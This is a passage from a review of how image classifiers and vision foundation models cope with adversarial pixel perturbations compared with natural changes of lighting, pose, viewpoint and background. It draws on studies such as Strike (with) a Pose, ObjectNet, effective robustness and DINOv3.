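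The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core rule while keeping the spurious one. They did not analyse adversarial training, so the theory does not yet cover a deep network that begins with a learned shortcut and then trains against pixel attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks. Their results mostly agree with the linear prediction, but ℓ∞ training reduced some networks' reliance on backgrounds, which their theorem cannot explain.

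## Experiments that attack the same network through the scene and through the pixels

To compare scene changes with pixel changes directly, researchers can place a renderer in front of a trained network and attack the same image through its pixels and through the lights, surfaces and poses that produced it. Zeng and colleagues ran both attacks on the same images in 2017. Most later studies attacked only the scene, so they show how fragile networks are but not which kind of change is worse.

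### Both attacks under one limit

Zeng and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the older AlexNet. Both had learned from ImageNet photographs and then from renders of objects in ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. ResNet-34 classified 79.35 per cent of new renders correctly. As targets they took 233 renders that both networks classified correctly and that ResNet-34 classified with high confidence. A differentiable renderer gave access to three groups of scene parameters:

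- surface normals, the direction in which each visible point of the object faces
- illumination, the amount of light arriving from each direction
- material, the way the surface reflects light

They measured every change in the finished image, whatever its cause, by its perceptibility, which is the square root of the average squared colour change per pixel, with colours running from 0 to 1. They give it in thousandths, so 5.1 is about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels. Each attack had up to 120 steps and could change no pixel by more than 18 levels. The table gives each attack's success rate, with its perceptibility in brackets. The last column is for a network that answers questions about simple rendered scenes.

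| What the attack changes | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Question-answering network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% (5.7) | 99.57% (5.1) | 96.33% (2.1) |
| Surface normals | 89.27% (10.8) | 88.41% (9.3) | 83.67% (6.8) |
| Illumination | 29.61% (25.8) | 14.16% (29.3) | 48.67% (9.5) |
| Material | 18.88% (25.8) | 3.43% (55.2) | 8.33% (12.3) |
| All scene parameters | 94.42% (18.1) | 94.85% (16.4) | 90.67% (8.8) |

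On ResNet-34, the pixel attack succeeded on 232 of the 233 images, the illumination attack on 33 and the material attack on 8. The illumination and material changes that succeeded were also far easier to see than the pixel changes.

Changing all scene parameters together is nearly as effective as the pixel attack, but surface normals account for most of the effect. The normal map has an entry for every pixel, and altering one entry changes the shading only at that pixel. Altering the normals is therefore much like perturbing pixels, even though they are classed as a scene parameter. The attack also does not require the altered normals to form a surface that a solid object could have.

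The renderer Blender has no such map, only the 14 numbers for lights, colour, position and rotation. Scene attacks that changed these numbers succeeded on 14 of 102 images for AlexNet and 6 of 102 for ResNet-34. Pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 images for AlexNet and all 102 for ResNet-34.

The pixel attack was bound to beat the scene attack if both searches were equally good, because a pixel attacker can reproduce any image that a scene change produces within the budget by adding the difference between the two renders. Scene changes cannot reproduce every pixel perturbation. The experiment measures the size of the gap, but some of that gap may come from the search. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger optimiser would find more scene attacks. The cap of 18 levels was not the obstacle for the scene attacks. On ResNet-34, it affected an average of 6.3 pixels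 in a 448 by 448 image for normals, and none for material.

Scene attacks have the clear advantage that a person can interpret them. For individual images, Zeng and colleagues switched the four groups of Blender parameters on and off in all 16 combinations. In one case, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to a colour change caused a drop of 26 per cent. A test that varies one parameter at a time would have missed this failure.

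### Why scene changes could not reproduce the pixel attacks

Zeng and colleagues also tried to explain the pixel attacks in physical terms. For each successfully attacked image, they searched for normals, lighting and material that would produce a similar render, using three step sizes and two optimisers. For AlexNet, the distance between the render and the attacked image hardly fell. Only 8 renders kept the wrong label, and the network classified the vast majority correctly again.

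Two neighbouring pixels on a flat, evenly painted panel show why. Suppose both have the value 100, and the attack raises one to 102 and lowers the other to 98. A change of light or material affects both pixels alike, so the render gives them a common value v. The total error is |102 − v| + |98 − v|, which equals 4 for every v from 98 to 102 and is larger outside that range. No change of light or material brings the error below its starting value, so the search has no direction of improvement. Repainting the panel dot by dot would reproduce the attack exactly, but changing the surface colour separately at each pixel is equivalent to the pixel attack.

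The renderer was imperfect, and a failed search does not prove that no matching scene exists. Still, the result is consistent with rendered images forming a thin sheet in pixel space. The attack pushes the image off the sheet, and the nearest point on the sheet is usually close to where the image started. Zeng and colleagues suggest using this as a defence, by estimating the scene behind a suspicious image and rendering it again.

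### Any pose at all

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, set no limit on how much the pixels could change. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, all from ImageNet classes that occur around traffic, such as school bus, fire engine and traffic light. They then placed each object at a random position, distance and three-axis rotation against a plain grey background. Inception-v3 classifies 77.45 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Across three million renders per object, its median accuracy was 3.09 per cent, ranging from 0.29 per cent for the jeep to 49.88 per cent for the umbrella. The network did badly on the median object in bright, medium and dark light.

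The 3.09 per cent is an average over a distribution of poses that does not occur on real roads. An upside-down bus seen from below counts as much as an upright one seen from the front, and in many renders the object is far away and small. The figure therefore measures how little of the pose space the network can handle, and it is weak evidence about error rates in traffic.

Distance alone doesn't explain the failures. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random search with three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, the error rates were 4, 4 and 5 per cent. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of 47 and 48 per cent, but many of the wrong answers were similar objects, such as "golf ball".

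They also started from a correctly classified pose, resampled one parameter 100 times, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The typical values were 8.02 degrees of pitch, 9.17 degrees of roll, 10.31 degrees of yaw, and a sideways shift of 2 pixels. A finer search could only lower these figures.

These results are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues. Turning a bus by 8 degrees moves its edges across the image, and like the shifted lane marking, it can change some pixels by nearly the full range. The 2017 experiment excluded almost all such images. It tested which route does more damage when the change must stay hard to see, as in a concealed attack. Alcorn and colleagues tested how much of an object's pose space a network can handle, which matters for reliability when nobody is attacking. A network can resist small changes of light and angle around a familiar view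 and still fail on most other views.

Alcorn and colleagues reported that nearly all failures transferred to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet also misclassified a median of 99.9 per cent and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses anyway. The result for YOLOv3, which locates and names objects, is more informative. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, compared with about 19 per cent of those that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and confidently.

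The failures look like distribution shift. For a sample of the misclassified poses, Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class and found none in a similar pose. Photographers rarely take pictures of buses from underneath, for example. The experiment can't show whether the network relies on spurious backgrounds, because the renders had no background.

Training on misclassified renders greatly reduced a network's errors on the rendered objects, but helped much less with other objects from the same classes. Alcorn and colleagues added 30 classes of these renders to ImageNet, with 1,300 training images each, and trained an AlexNet on the whole set. On random poses of the 30 objects, the median error fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On seven other objects from the same classes, it only fell from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent. They suspected that the added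 renders had taught the network to use the grey background to tell the new classes from the old ones, and then some feature other than shape to tell the 30 objects apart.

### Lighting and shape

Liu and colleagues applied a perturbation budget to the scene instead of the pixels. They described the lighting around an object with 147 coefficients and its shape with more than 10,000 surface points, then used gradients to change one or the other. New lighting alone made a ResNet-101 network classify a street sign as a water tower. Small movements of the surface made the network classify a banana as a slug, and a 3D model of a jaguar as a cat from one side and a dog from the other. The lighting changes could alter some pixels by 82 per cent of the full range, about 26 times a pixel budget of 8/255, and still look natural.

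A sky model with only three parameters, for cloudiness and the sun's position, also produced errors, but they were harder to find. The success of a "lighting attack" therefore depends heavily on how many parameters describe the light. Most of the 147 coefficients don't correspond to anything that could change independently in real weather.

An attack on the scene should also keep working as the camera moves, and lighting attacks did so far more often than shape attacks. Liu and colleagues took 500 views that the network classified correctly, optimised each attack on one or five of them, and tested it on all 500. Lighting optimised for one view caused errors in 29.4 per cent of views, and lighting optimised for five views caused errors in 64.2 per cent. For shape, the figures were 0.6 and 3.6 per cent.

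The errors carried over to other networks at rates of 43.5 to 81.2 per cent for lighting and 40.1 to 71.1 per cent for shape. Because the changes were small, these figures are not inflated by a near-total failure rate, as the figures for random poses were.

In the most practical experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on 500 real photographs of oranges under patterns of projected light. Average accuracy was 4.6 per cent. Adding 100 training images with random lighting raised it to 40.4 per cent, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting raised it to 65.8 per cent. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at about 77 per cent in all three cases. Random lighting accounted for more than half of the total gain, and choosing the lighting adversarially added the rest. The test covered a single type of object in a laboratory and did not include any network trained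 against pixel attacks.

### Gradients against plain sampling

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) converted three standard pixel attacks into scene attacks by passing the gradient through the renderer. The attacks targeted VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using rendered images of ShapeNet objects in 12 classes. The gradient attacks could change both the camera angle and the object's surface points in five steps.

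For comparison, Jain and colleagues tried five camera angles per image and counted an error if the network failed at any of them. They drew the angles either at random or from a Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Search | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Gradient, repeated sign steps | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Gradient descent within a limit | 65.7% | 61.2% |
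| Gradient, Carlini–Wagner method | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Five random angles within ±43 degrees | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Five Halton angles within ±43 degrees | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Five random angles within ±17 degrees | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Five Halton angles within ±17 degrees | 75.7% | 79.3% |

Halton sampling over the wide range caused the most errors in both networks. On VGG-16, the sign-step attack took five steps of 0.15 radians, so it could turn the camera by at most 43 degrees, the same limit as the sampling. On ResNet-50, its steps were three times as long, but it still found fewer errors than Halton sampling. Halton sampling also beat random angles by a surprisingly large margin, given that both methods try five points in the same range, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But the overall pattern fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that gradient-based search gets stuck when there are only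 a few parameters to search.

Gradients did help Alcorn and colleagues with the harder task of finding a pose that produces one particular wrong answer. From a starting point found by random search, a search guided by estimated gradients reached the chosen answer in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 78 per cent for further random search.

Changes in camera angle caused most of the loss in accuracy in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. Under the Carlini–Wagner method, VGG-16's accuracy was 89.2 per cent when only the surface points changed and 54.3 per cent when only the angle changed. Lighting had no effect on accuracy. Taken with the results of Liu and colleagues, this shows that a finding about lighting applies only to the description of the light and the permitted range used in the experiment.

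They also attacked SqueezeDet, an object detector, on computer-generated street scenes. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 99.4 before the attacks. Small changes to one property at a time, including weather, car colour and foliage, left the score at 98.2 or higher. Moving and rotating the cars together lowered it to 82, and deforming their shapes as well lowered it to 65.9.

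Retraining on the altered images worked well for VGG-16. In the best case, accuracy under fresh attacks rose from 48.3–68.5 per cent to 87.9–91.8 per cent. ResNet-50 did much worse. After retraining, it classified the old counterexamples correctly, but a fresh attack by limited gradient descent reduced the accuracy of the three retrained versions to 33.1–58.6 per cent. The original network's accuracy under that attack was 61.2 per cent, on a larger test set. Defences against pixel attacks can also look effective when tested only on old attacks, and scene defences likewise need to be tested on fresh ones.

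### Maps of where a network works

A search for errors finds single points but does not measure the size of the safe areas between them. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) mapped those areas in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They moved a camera around 100 ShapeNet objects in 3-degree steps, covering a full circle horizontally and elevations from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead. At each position, they recorded the network's confidence in the correct class.

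The maps contain "semantic traps", small areas of failure surrounded by views that the network classifies with high confidence. For one teapot, a slight turn reduced Inception-v3's confidence from 100 per cent to almost zero. A test that samples only widely spaced views can miss such a trap.

A full grid soon requires too many renders, about 10¹⁸ for eight parameters with 180 values each. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start with a tiny box around one view and move its sides outwards for as long as the network's confidence inside the box stays high. They measure robustness as the average size of the final boxes, as a share of the whole map.

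| Network | Robust share of the map | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception-v3 has the lowest error on photographs but also the smallest robust share, so accuracy on photographs does not guarantee robustness to changes in viewpoint. ResNet-50's lead is less certain, because Hamdi and Ghanem only accepted objects on which a ResNet had reached a minimum average confidence over the map, which favours that network. Their method also estimates confidence inside a box from values at and around its corners, so a box can still contain the kind of trap seen in the full maps. The robust share is therefore an estimate and falls far short of certified robustness.

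When Hamdi and Ghanem averaged the maps of the four networks, some gaps remained. All four networks had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers took the shared gaps as a sign that ImageNet has few photographs from those angles. This agrees with Alcorn and colleagues' failed search for similar poses.

### Are the renders to blame?

For a network trained on photographs, rendered images may be out of distribution in any pose. If so, the errors would reveal a weakness in handling computer graphics. Correctly classifying the same object from another angle doesn't rule this out, because the unfamiliar style could lower the network's confidence so much that any small change alters its classification.

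Training a network on renders removes much of the mismatch between its training data and the test images. Zeng and colleagues trained whole networks this way, and Jain and colleagues trained the final layer of their classifiers. For the street scenes, the software reconstructed each picture before changing it, which left visible flaws. Jain and colleagues therefore reconstructed 6,339 pictures without changing the scenes and retrained the detector on the results, so that the flaws alone could not explain later errors. They also showed altered ShapeNet renders to 30 people, who named the object correctly 98 per cent of the time and rated realism at 6.35 out of 10 on average. However, a network adapted to renders is no longer the one people use on photographs.

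Alcorn and colleagues left Inception-v3 unchanged and tested the renders. The network classified 83.23 per cent of them correctly in ordinary poses, slightly above its accuracy on ImageNet photographs, but the researchers had chosen the objects partly for being easy to recognise. They also compared 56 photographs with matching renders, and the network's top label was the same for both images in 71.43 per cent of the pairs. Finally, they collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 misclassified and rendered the same objects in the same poses. Where the photograph looked unusual, the network also misclassified 98.3 per cent of the renders. This is weak evidence that the renders are realistic, because the network misclassifies about 97 per cent of random poses anyway. The photographs are better evidence, as are videos in which the network misclassified a phone, a street sign, an umbrella and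 a pair of jeans at odd angles. They show that such errors occur without a renderer, but not how often.

Liu and colleagues used a renderer that left out shiny surfaces, cast shadows and light that bounces between objects, so their test on real oranges was especially necessary. Hamdi and Ghanem made no comparison with photographs, so their ranking of networks could partly reflect how well each one handles simple graphics.

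The objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general finding, because the soccer balls and the failures on real photographs are hard to explain by graphics alone.

### Newer vision models

Later work has mostly tested unusual viewpoints without a matching pixel attack, so the equal-budget comparison of 2017 still covers only networks that are now obsolete. The near-total failure on random poses is also specific to the networks of its time. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, a 2022 study, found that very large networks trained on very large datasets were "quite robust" to such poses. Its examples were Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, and SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images.

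Ollikka (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rated SWAG less favourably, counting it among the brittle models with Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and SigLIP. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and did very well. The two assessments of SWAG may differ because Ollikka compared the models with people, who excel at this task. People lost their advantage when they saw each picture only briefly, which suggests that recognising an odd pose takes extra processing. Newer generations have since replaced the chatbots that Ollikka tested.

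In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined nine foundation models, general-purpose networks on which other systems build. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The researchers labelled as unstable the 3 per cent of views whose features differed most from those of neighbouring views. They sorted these into accidental views, where the angle hides the object's shape, as when a painting appears edge-on, and out-of-distribution views, which are rare in the training data.

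Out-of-distribution views are a better test of fragility than accidental views, which may not contain enough information for anyone to name the object. CLIP, which matches images to text, placed the right label among its first five guesses for 68.74 per cent of stable renders and 42.56 per cent of out-of-distribution ones. On frames from real videos, its first guess was right for 78.58 per cent of stable views and 68.45 per cent of out-of-distribution ones. The drop was smaller on the videos, but they show different objects from the renders, so the difference can't be attributed to rendering alone.

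With a classification layer trained on top of the features, some models lost little accuracy. On the real frames, SigLip went from 99.85 per cent on stable views to 99.10 per cent on out-of-distribution views, while DINOv2 fell from 98.94 to 84.01 per cent. Each model has its own list of unstable views, so these figures are not directly comparable between models. The lists of out-of-distribution views overlapped by only 12 per cent on average. The older networks that Hamdi and Ghanem tested had some gaps in common, but they had been trained on the same data. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the disagreement among the newer models to differences in data, architecture and training.

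*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well more recent models mark out objects from viewpoints far from the reference views. DINOv3 did best overall, and DINOv2, DINO and CLIP were also robust, while SigLIP2 and TIPS lost much of their accuracy at extreme angles. But at the most extreme angles, DINOv3 was among the worst models on coat racks and guitar stands.

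## Surveys of many models: does pixel robustness predict robustness to natural change?

Experiments on a single network can show how it fails, but it takes a survey of many networks on many test sets to show whether those that resist pixel changes also cope better with natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 with some form of robustness training or design, and 30 trained on much larger image collections.

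Taori and colleagues called a distribution shift synthetic if someone had altered existing images to create it. Their synthetic tests included 38 corruptions, images repainted in other styles, and projected gradient descent with budgets of up to 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. They called a shift natural if the test set contained only unaltered images, and used these sets:

- ImageNetV2, new photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the procedure behind the ImageNet test set
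- ObjectNet, photographs of household objects in varied rooms and poses
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, two sets of video frames
- ImageNet-A, photographs that its makers kept only if a ResNet-50 network misclassified them

Natural shift is a broader category than semantic scene variation. Only ObjectNet varies chosen scene parameters, while the other shifts include whatever happened to differ between two image collections.

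### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues argued that a high score on a shifted test set may have nothing to do with robustness, because accuracy on ordinary photographs is a confounder. In their example, model A classifies 80 per cent of ordinary photographs and 75 per cent of shifted ones correctly, while model B classifies 90 and 76 per cent correctly. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy falls by 14 points and A's by only 5.

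Their remedy was to plot each model's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy, fit a line to the models without robustness training, and measure how far any given model lies above it. That distance is the model's effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the ordinary accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. The line is straight on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p):

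ln[β/(1 − β)] = a · ln[x/(1 − x)] + b

Suppose a = 1 and b = ln 0.6, so the shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.6. Model A has ordinary odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts 2.4 to 1, or 70.6 per cent. Its actual accuracy under the shift is 75 per cent, so its effective robustness is +4.4 points. Model B has ordinary odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts 5.4 to 1, or 84.4 per cent. Its effective robustness is −8.4 points.

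A model can lie above the line and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues therefore report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the training causes, alongside effective robustness, and a useful method has to raise both. Suppose robustness training lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent and its shifted accuracy from 70.6 to 52 per cent. The line predicts 47.4 per cent shifted accuracy for the new model, so its effective robustness is +4.6 points, but its relative robustness is −18.6 points.

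### Little transfer from pixels to natural shifts

A model's accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted its accuracy on the shifted test sets very closely. Among standard models, a linear fit explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95 per cent of it on ObjectNet. Years of new architectures had raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test sets, but had hardly raised shifted accuracy above what the fit predicted.

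Models' effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). For corruptions, the correlation was 0.24. Results on the other natural test sets led to similar conclusions. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but training on blurred or brightened images did not substantially improve effective robustness on new datasets.

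The correlation coefficients are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly every model falls on the line, which leaves little variation for any other measure to predict. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the leading outliers on these datasets had an effective robustness of only about 2 points, so a correlation near zero is unsurprising. The finding that almost no robustness training moved a model off the line is stronger evidence.

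A correlation across these models is also hard to explain, because they differ in architecture, training data and training method all at once. The surveys also compare worst-case attacks on pixels with average-case tests on new scenes, so the two tests differ in both what is changed and how the changes are chosen. Comparing networks that differ mainly in their training, as Moayeri and colleagues did with adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, comes closer to isolating the effect of training.

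Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and in 2020 the gains were small and inconsistent. Noisy Student, which used 300 million extra images, reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images fell slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and found that using less data reduced accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Any benefit from the larger datasets therefore probably did not come from their size alone.

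### Video frames and drawings

Adversarial training did help with small changes between video frames. In this test, a model is given a frame and up to ten near-identical frames on either side, and counts as correct only if it classifies all of these frames correctly. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust.

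This exception makes sense because the video test, like a pixel attack, involves small changes and counts the worst case within a neighbourhood. But the benefit was mostly in consistency. Relative robustness for ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on the worst frames than its adversarially trained versions.

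ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, was a less expected exception. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of +5.7, so the training helped by both measures. A plausible reason is that a drawing keeps an object's outline but loses its fine texture, which adversarial training discourages networks from using. The 2020 results therefore show some transfer, but it depended on the kind of natural change and was largely absent for new photographs of ordinary objects.

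### ObjectNet: changing background, rotation and viewpoint

*ObjectNet* comes closest to a semantic scene search with real photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built it by paying 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app gave each person a randomly chosen object, one of four rooms to put it in, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles, all also chosen at random. An animated box on the phone's screen showed the pose, and people matched it to within about 20 degrees. The dataset contains 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs and covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

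The random choices break correlations that a network could otherwise exploit. In ImageNet, chairs mostly stand upright in rooms where people expect chairs, while in ObjectNet a chair may lie on its back in a bathroom. The objects are otherwise easy to see because they are centred and rarely hidden. Seven people who named the objects were right about 95 per cent of the time.

Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152, for example, classified 29 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed about the same. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per class raised its accuracy to 39 per cent, and 64 images per class raised it to 50 per cent. On eleven other datasets, earlier researchers had gained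 an average of about 37 points from eight images per class. The difficulty therefore went beyond an unfamiliar style of photograph that a few training images could correct for.

Barbu and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the three controls. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures probably overstate the effects, because they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. With about 40 photographs per class and background, chance alone would separate the best and worst backgrounds by about ten points. The rotation result is more credible, because networks of the same period did badly on the random poses tested by Alcorn and colleagues.

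### Common corruptions after web-scale training

ImageNet-C was a hard test when Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it. Current models do far better, but the test may no longer measure how well they generalise. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a collection of image–text pairs from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression. These corruptions are not new to a network trained on such pictures, so its high score may instead reflect a smaller gap between training and test data.

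To restore the novelty, Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph using other pictures as small tiles, or covering it in geometric shapes. They tested 58 models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores were similar on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new distortions, so models that look equally robust on one set of distortions can differ a lot on another. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, whereas people had outperformed machines on earlier tests of this kind.

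All six distortions edit photographs, so they test generalisation to unusual pixels rather than unusual scenes. The argument about web data also applies to scenes. Pictures of a chair on its back in a bathroom are unusual in ImageNet, but a collection of several billion pictures probably contains some.

### How far the gap has closed

*DINOv3* (2025) provides the clearest comparison with 2019. It freezes recent image encoders, trains a single linear layer on ImageNet for each, and then uses that layer to classify images from the harder sets without further training.

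| Encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 81.7% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 80.2% | 89.0% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 86.9% | 19.6 |

The best of these encoders are 9 to 11 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The gap was previously 40 to 45 points, and the 2020 conclusion that more data brings only small gains is out of date. The models still make about four times as many errors as the people in Barbu and colleagues' test, although the people did a somewhat different task.

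ImageNet-A has lost even more of its difficulty, partly because its makers kept only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Filtering against one model makes a test set hard mainly for that model and its contemporaries. Weaker networks therefore scored close to the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing, but Taori and colleagues found that above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

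The table also shows that robustness to corruptions and robustness to unusual scenes are partly separate. DINOv2 has a much lower error on ImageNet-C than SigLIP 2, but its ObjectNet accuracy is 12 points lower. Across the nine encoders trained without ImageNet-style labels, lower corruption error correlates with higher ObjectNet accuracy, at 0.72. The correlation drops to 0.39 without Franca, the weakest of the nine, and neither figure controls for ordinary accuracy.

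Object detection has also improved. A detector built on a frozen DINOv3 scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which contains the same object classes under six kinds of distribution shift. Its COCO-O score was 36.8 points higher than its COCO score would predict, a gap called effective robustness.

Scale explains only part of this progress. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against corruptions, renditions, overlaid shapes and other visible changes. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. This failure rate fell on average by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, following the line 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training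 images). On that line, the rate is about 36 per cent for the smallest training set and 23 per cent for the largest.

On that line, a failure rate of 10 per cent would require more than 200 trillion images. The largest DINOv2 model reached 10.3 per cent with a carefully selected set of roughly 145 million, and SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse. A tenfold increase in model size went with a much larger reduction, of 13.4 points. Larger models usually also have more training data (the correlation is 0.59 in this sample), so these simple fits don't separate the effects of the two. Zimmerli and colleagues didn't include norm-bounded attacks, so their results apply only to visible change.

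The training recipe also matters when the data stay fixed. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the recipe at a time while training on the same 2.3 billion image–text pairs. Raising the final image resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet but 1.4 points on an average of six test sets that included ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Heavier cropping and random changes of brightness and colour added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. When classifying images by matching them to written class names, without any training on ImageNet labels, the finished model scored 88.2 per cent on the 113 shared ObjectNet classes and 79.0 per cent on all 313.

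### CLIP models with adversarial fine-tuning

CLIP is a useful test case because it has natural robustness without pixel robustness. *R-TPT* (2025) reports that CLIP performs well on four shifted versions of ImageNet, but a small pixel attack reduces its accuracy on ImageNet itself to 0.1 per cent. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images. If pixel robustness helped with natural change, these versions should do better than the original on difficult natural images.

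Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, put this to the test in an audit of 22 vision-language models, six of them adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. They used what they call natural adversarial scenarios:

- ImageNet-A
- photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat labelled "dog"
- generated pictures of animals in odd circumstances

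The adversarially fine-tuned versions did worse than standard CLIP in most cases, including on ImageNet-A (34.17 per cent accuracy) and the photographs with attached words (31.6 per cent). SigLIP 2, which had no adversarial fine-tuning, did best overall, including at outlining objects and answering questions about pictures.

The survey of generated animals is one of the few that searched for worst-case scenes. The search started with 20 written descriptions per animal. Over eight generations, a genetic algorithm combined and altered the descriptions, an image generator drew the results, and the algorithm favoured descriptions whose pictures fooled a classifier. One description was of two green dogs wearing clothes and stretching on a foggy day. Standard CLIP classified only 38.25 per cent of the final images correctly, with ten animals to choose from. To keep the pictures true to their labels,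 the search relied on CLIP's score for how well an image matched the animal's name. This is a weak safeguard because CLIP was also one of the models tested.

Ordinary accuracy could explain some of the fine-tuned models' poor results. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) gives scores on ImageNet for CLIP and three fine-tuned versions:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
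| CLIP | 59.73% | 1.20% |
| TeCoA | 34.89% | 18.89% |
| PMG | 36.12% | 21.43% |
| FARE | 48.79% | 14.00% |

These versions lost between 11 and 25 points of ordinary accuracy, enough to lower their scores on almost any other test. They were trained on Tiny ImageNet, a small dataset, and the loss may be smaller for the versions in the audit. Jia and colleagues describe those as comparable to standard CLIP on ImageNet, though they also say that such models often do worse on standard benchmarks. Without a fitted line, it's unclear how much of the difference remains after allowing for ordinary accuracy. This is a particular problem for ImageNet-A, where small differences in ordinary accuracy went with large differences in score. The audit is good evidence that adversarial fine-tuning brings no general protection against natural change, but weaker evidence that it creates new vulnerabilities.

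Better fine-tuning may reduce this drawback. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps CLIP's original training objective, matching images to text, while fine-tuning on attacked images, and reports better robustness across datasets and domain shifts. This result doesn't contradict the audit, because the method is designed to resist attacks on unfamiliar datasets, and a model that resists pixel attacks on many kinds of image can still mistake a labelled cat for a dog.

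### Frontier multimodal models

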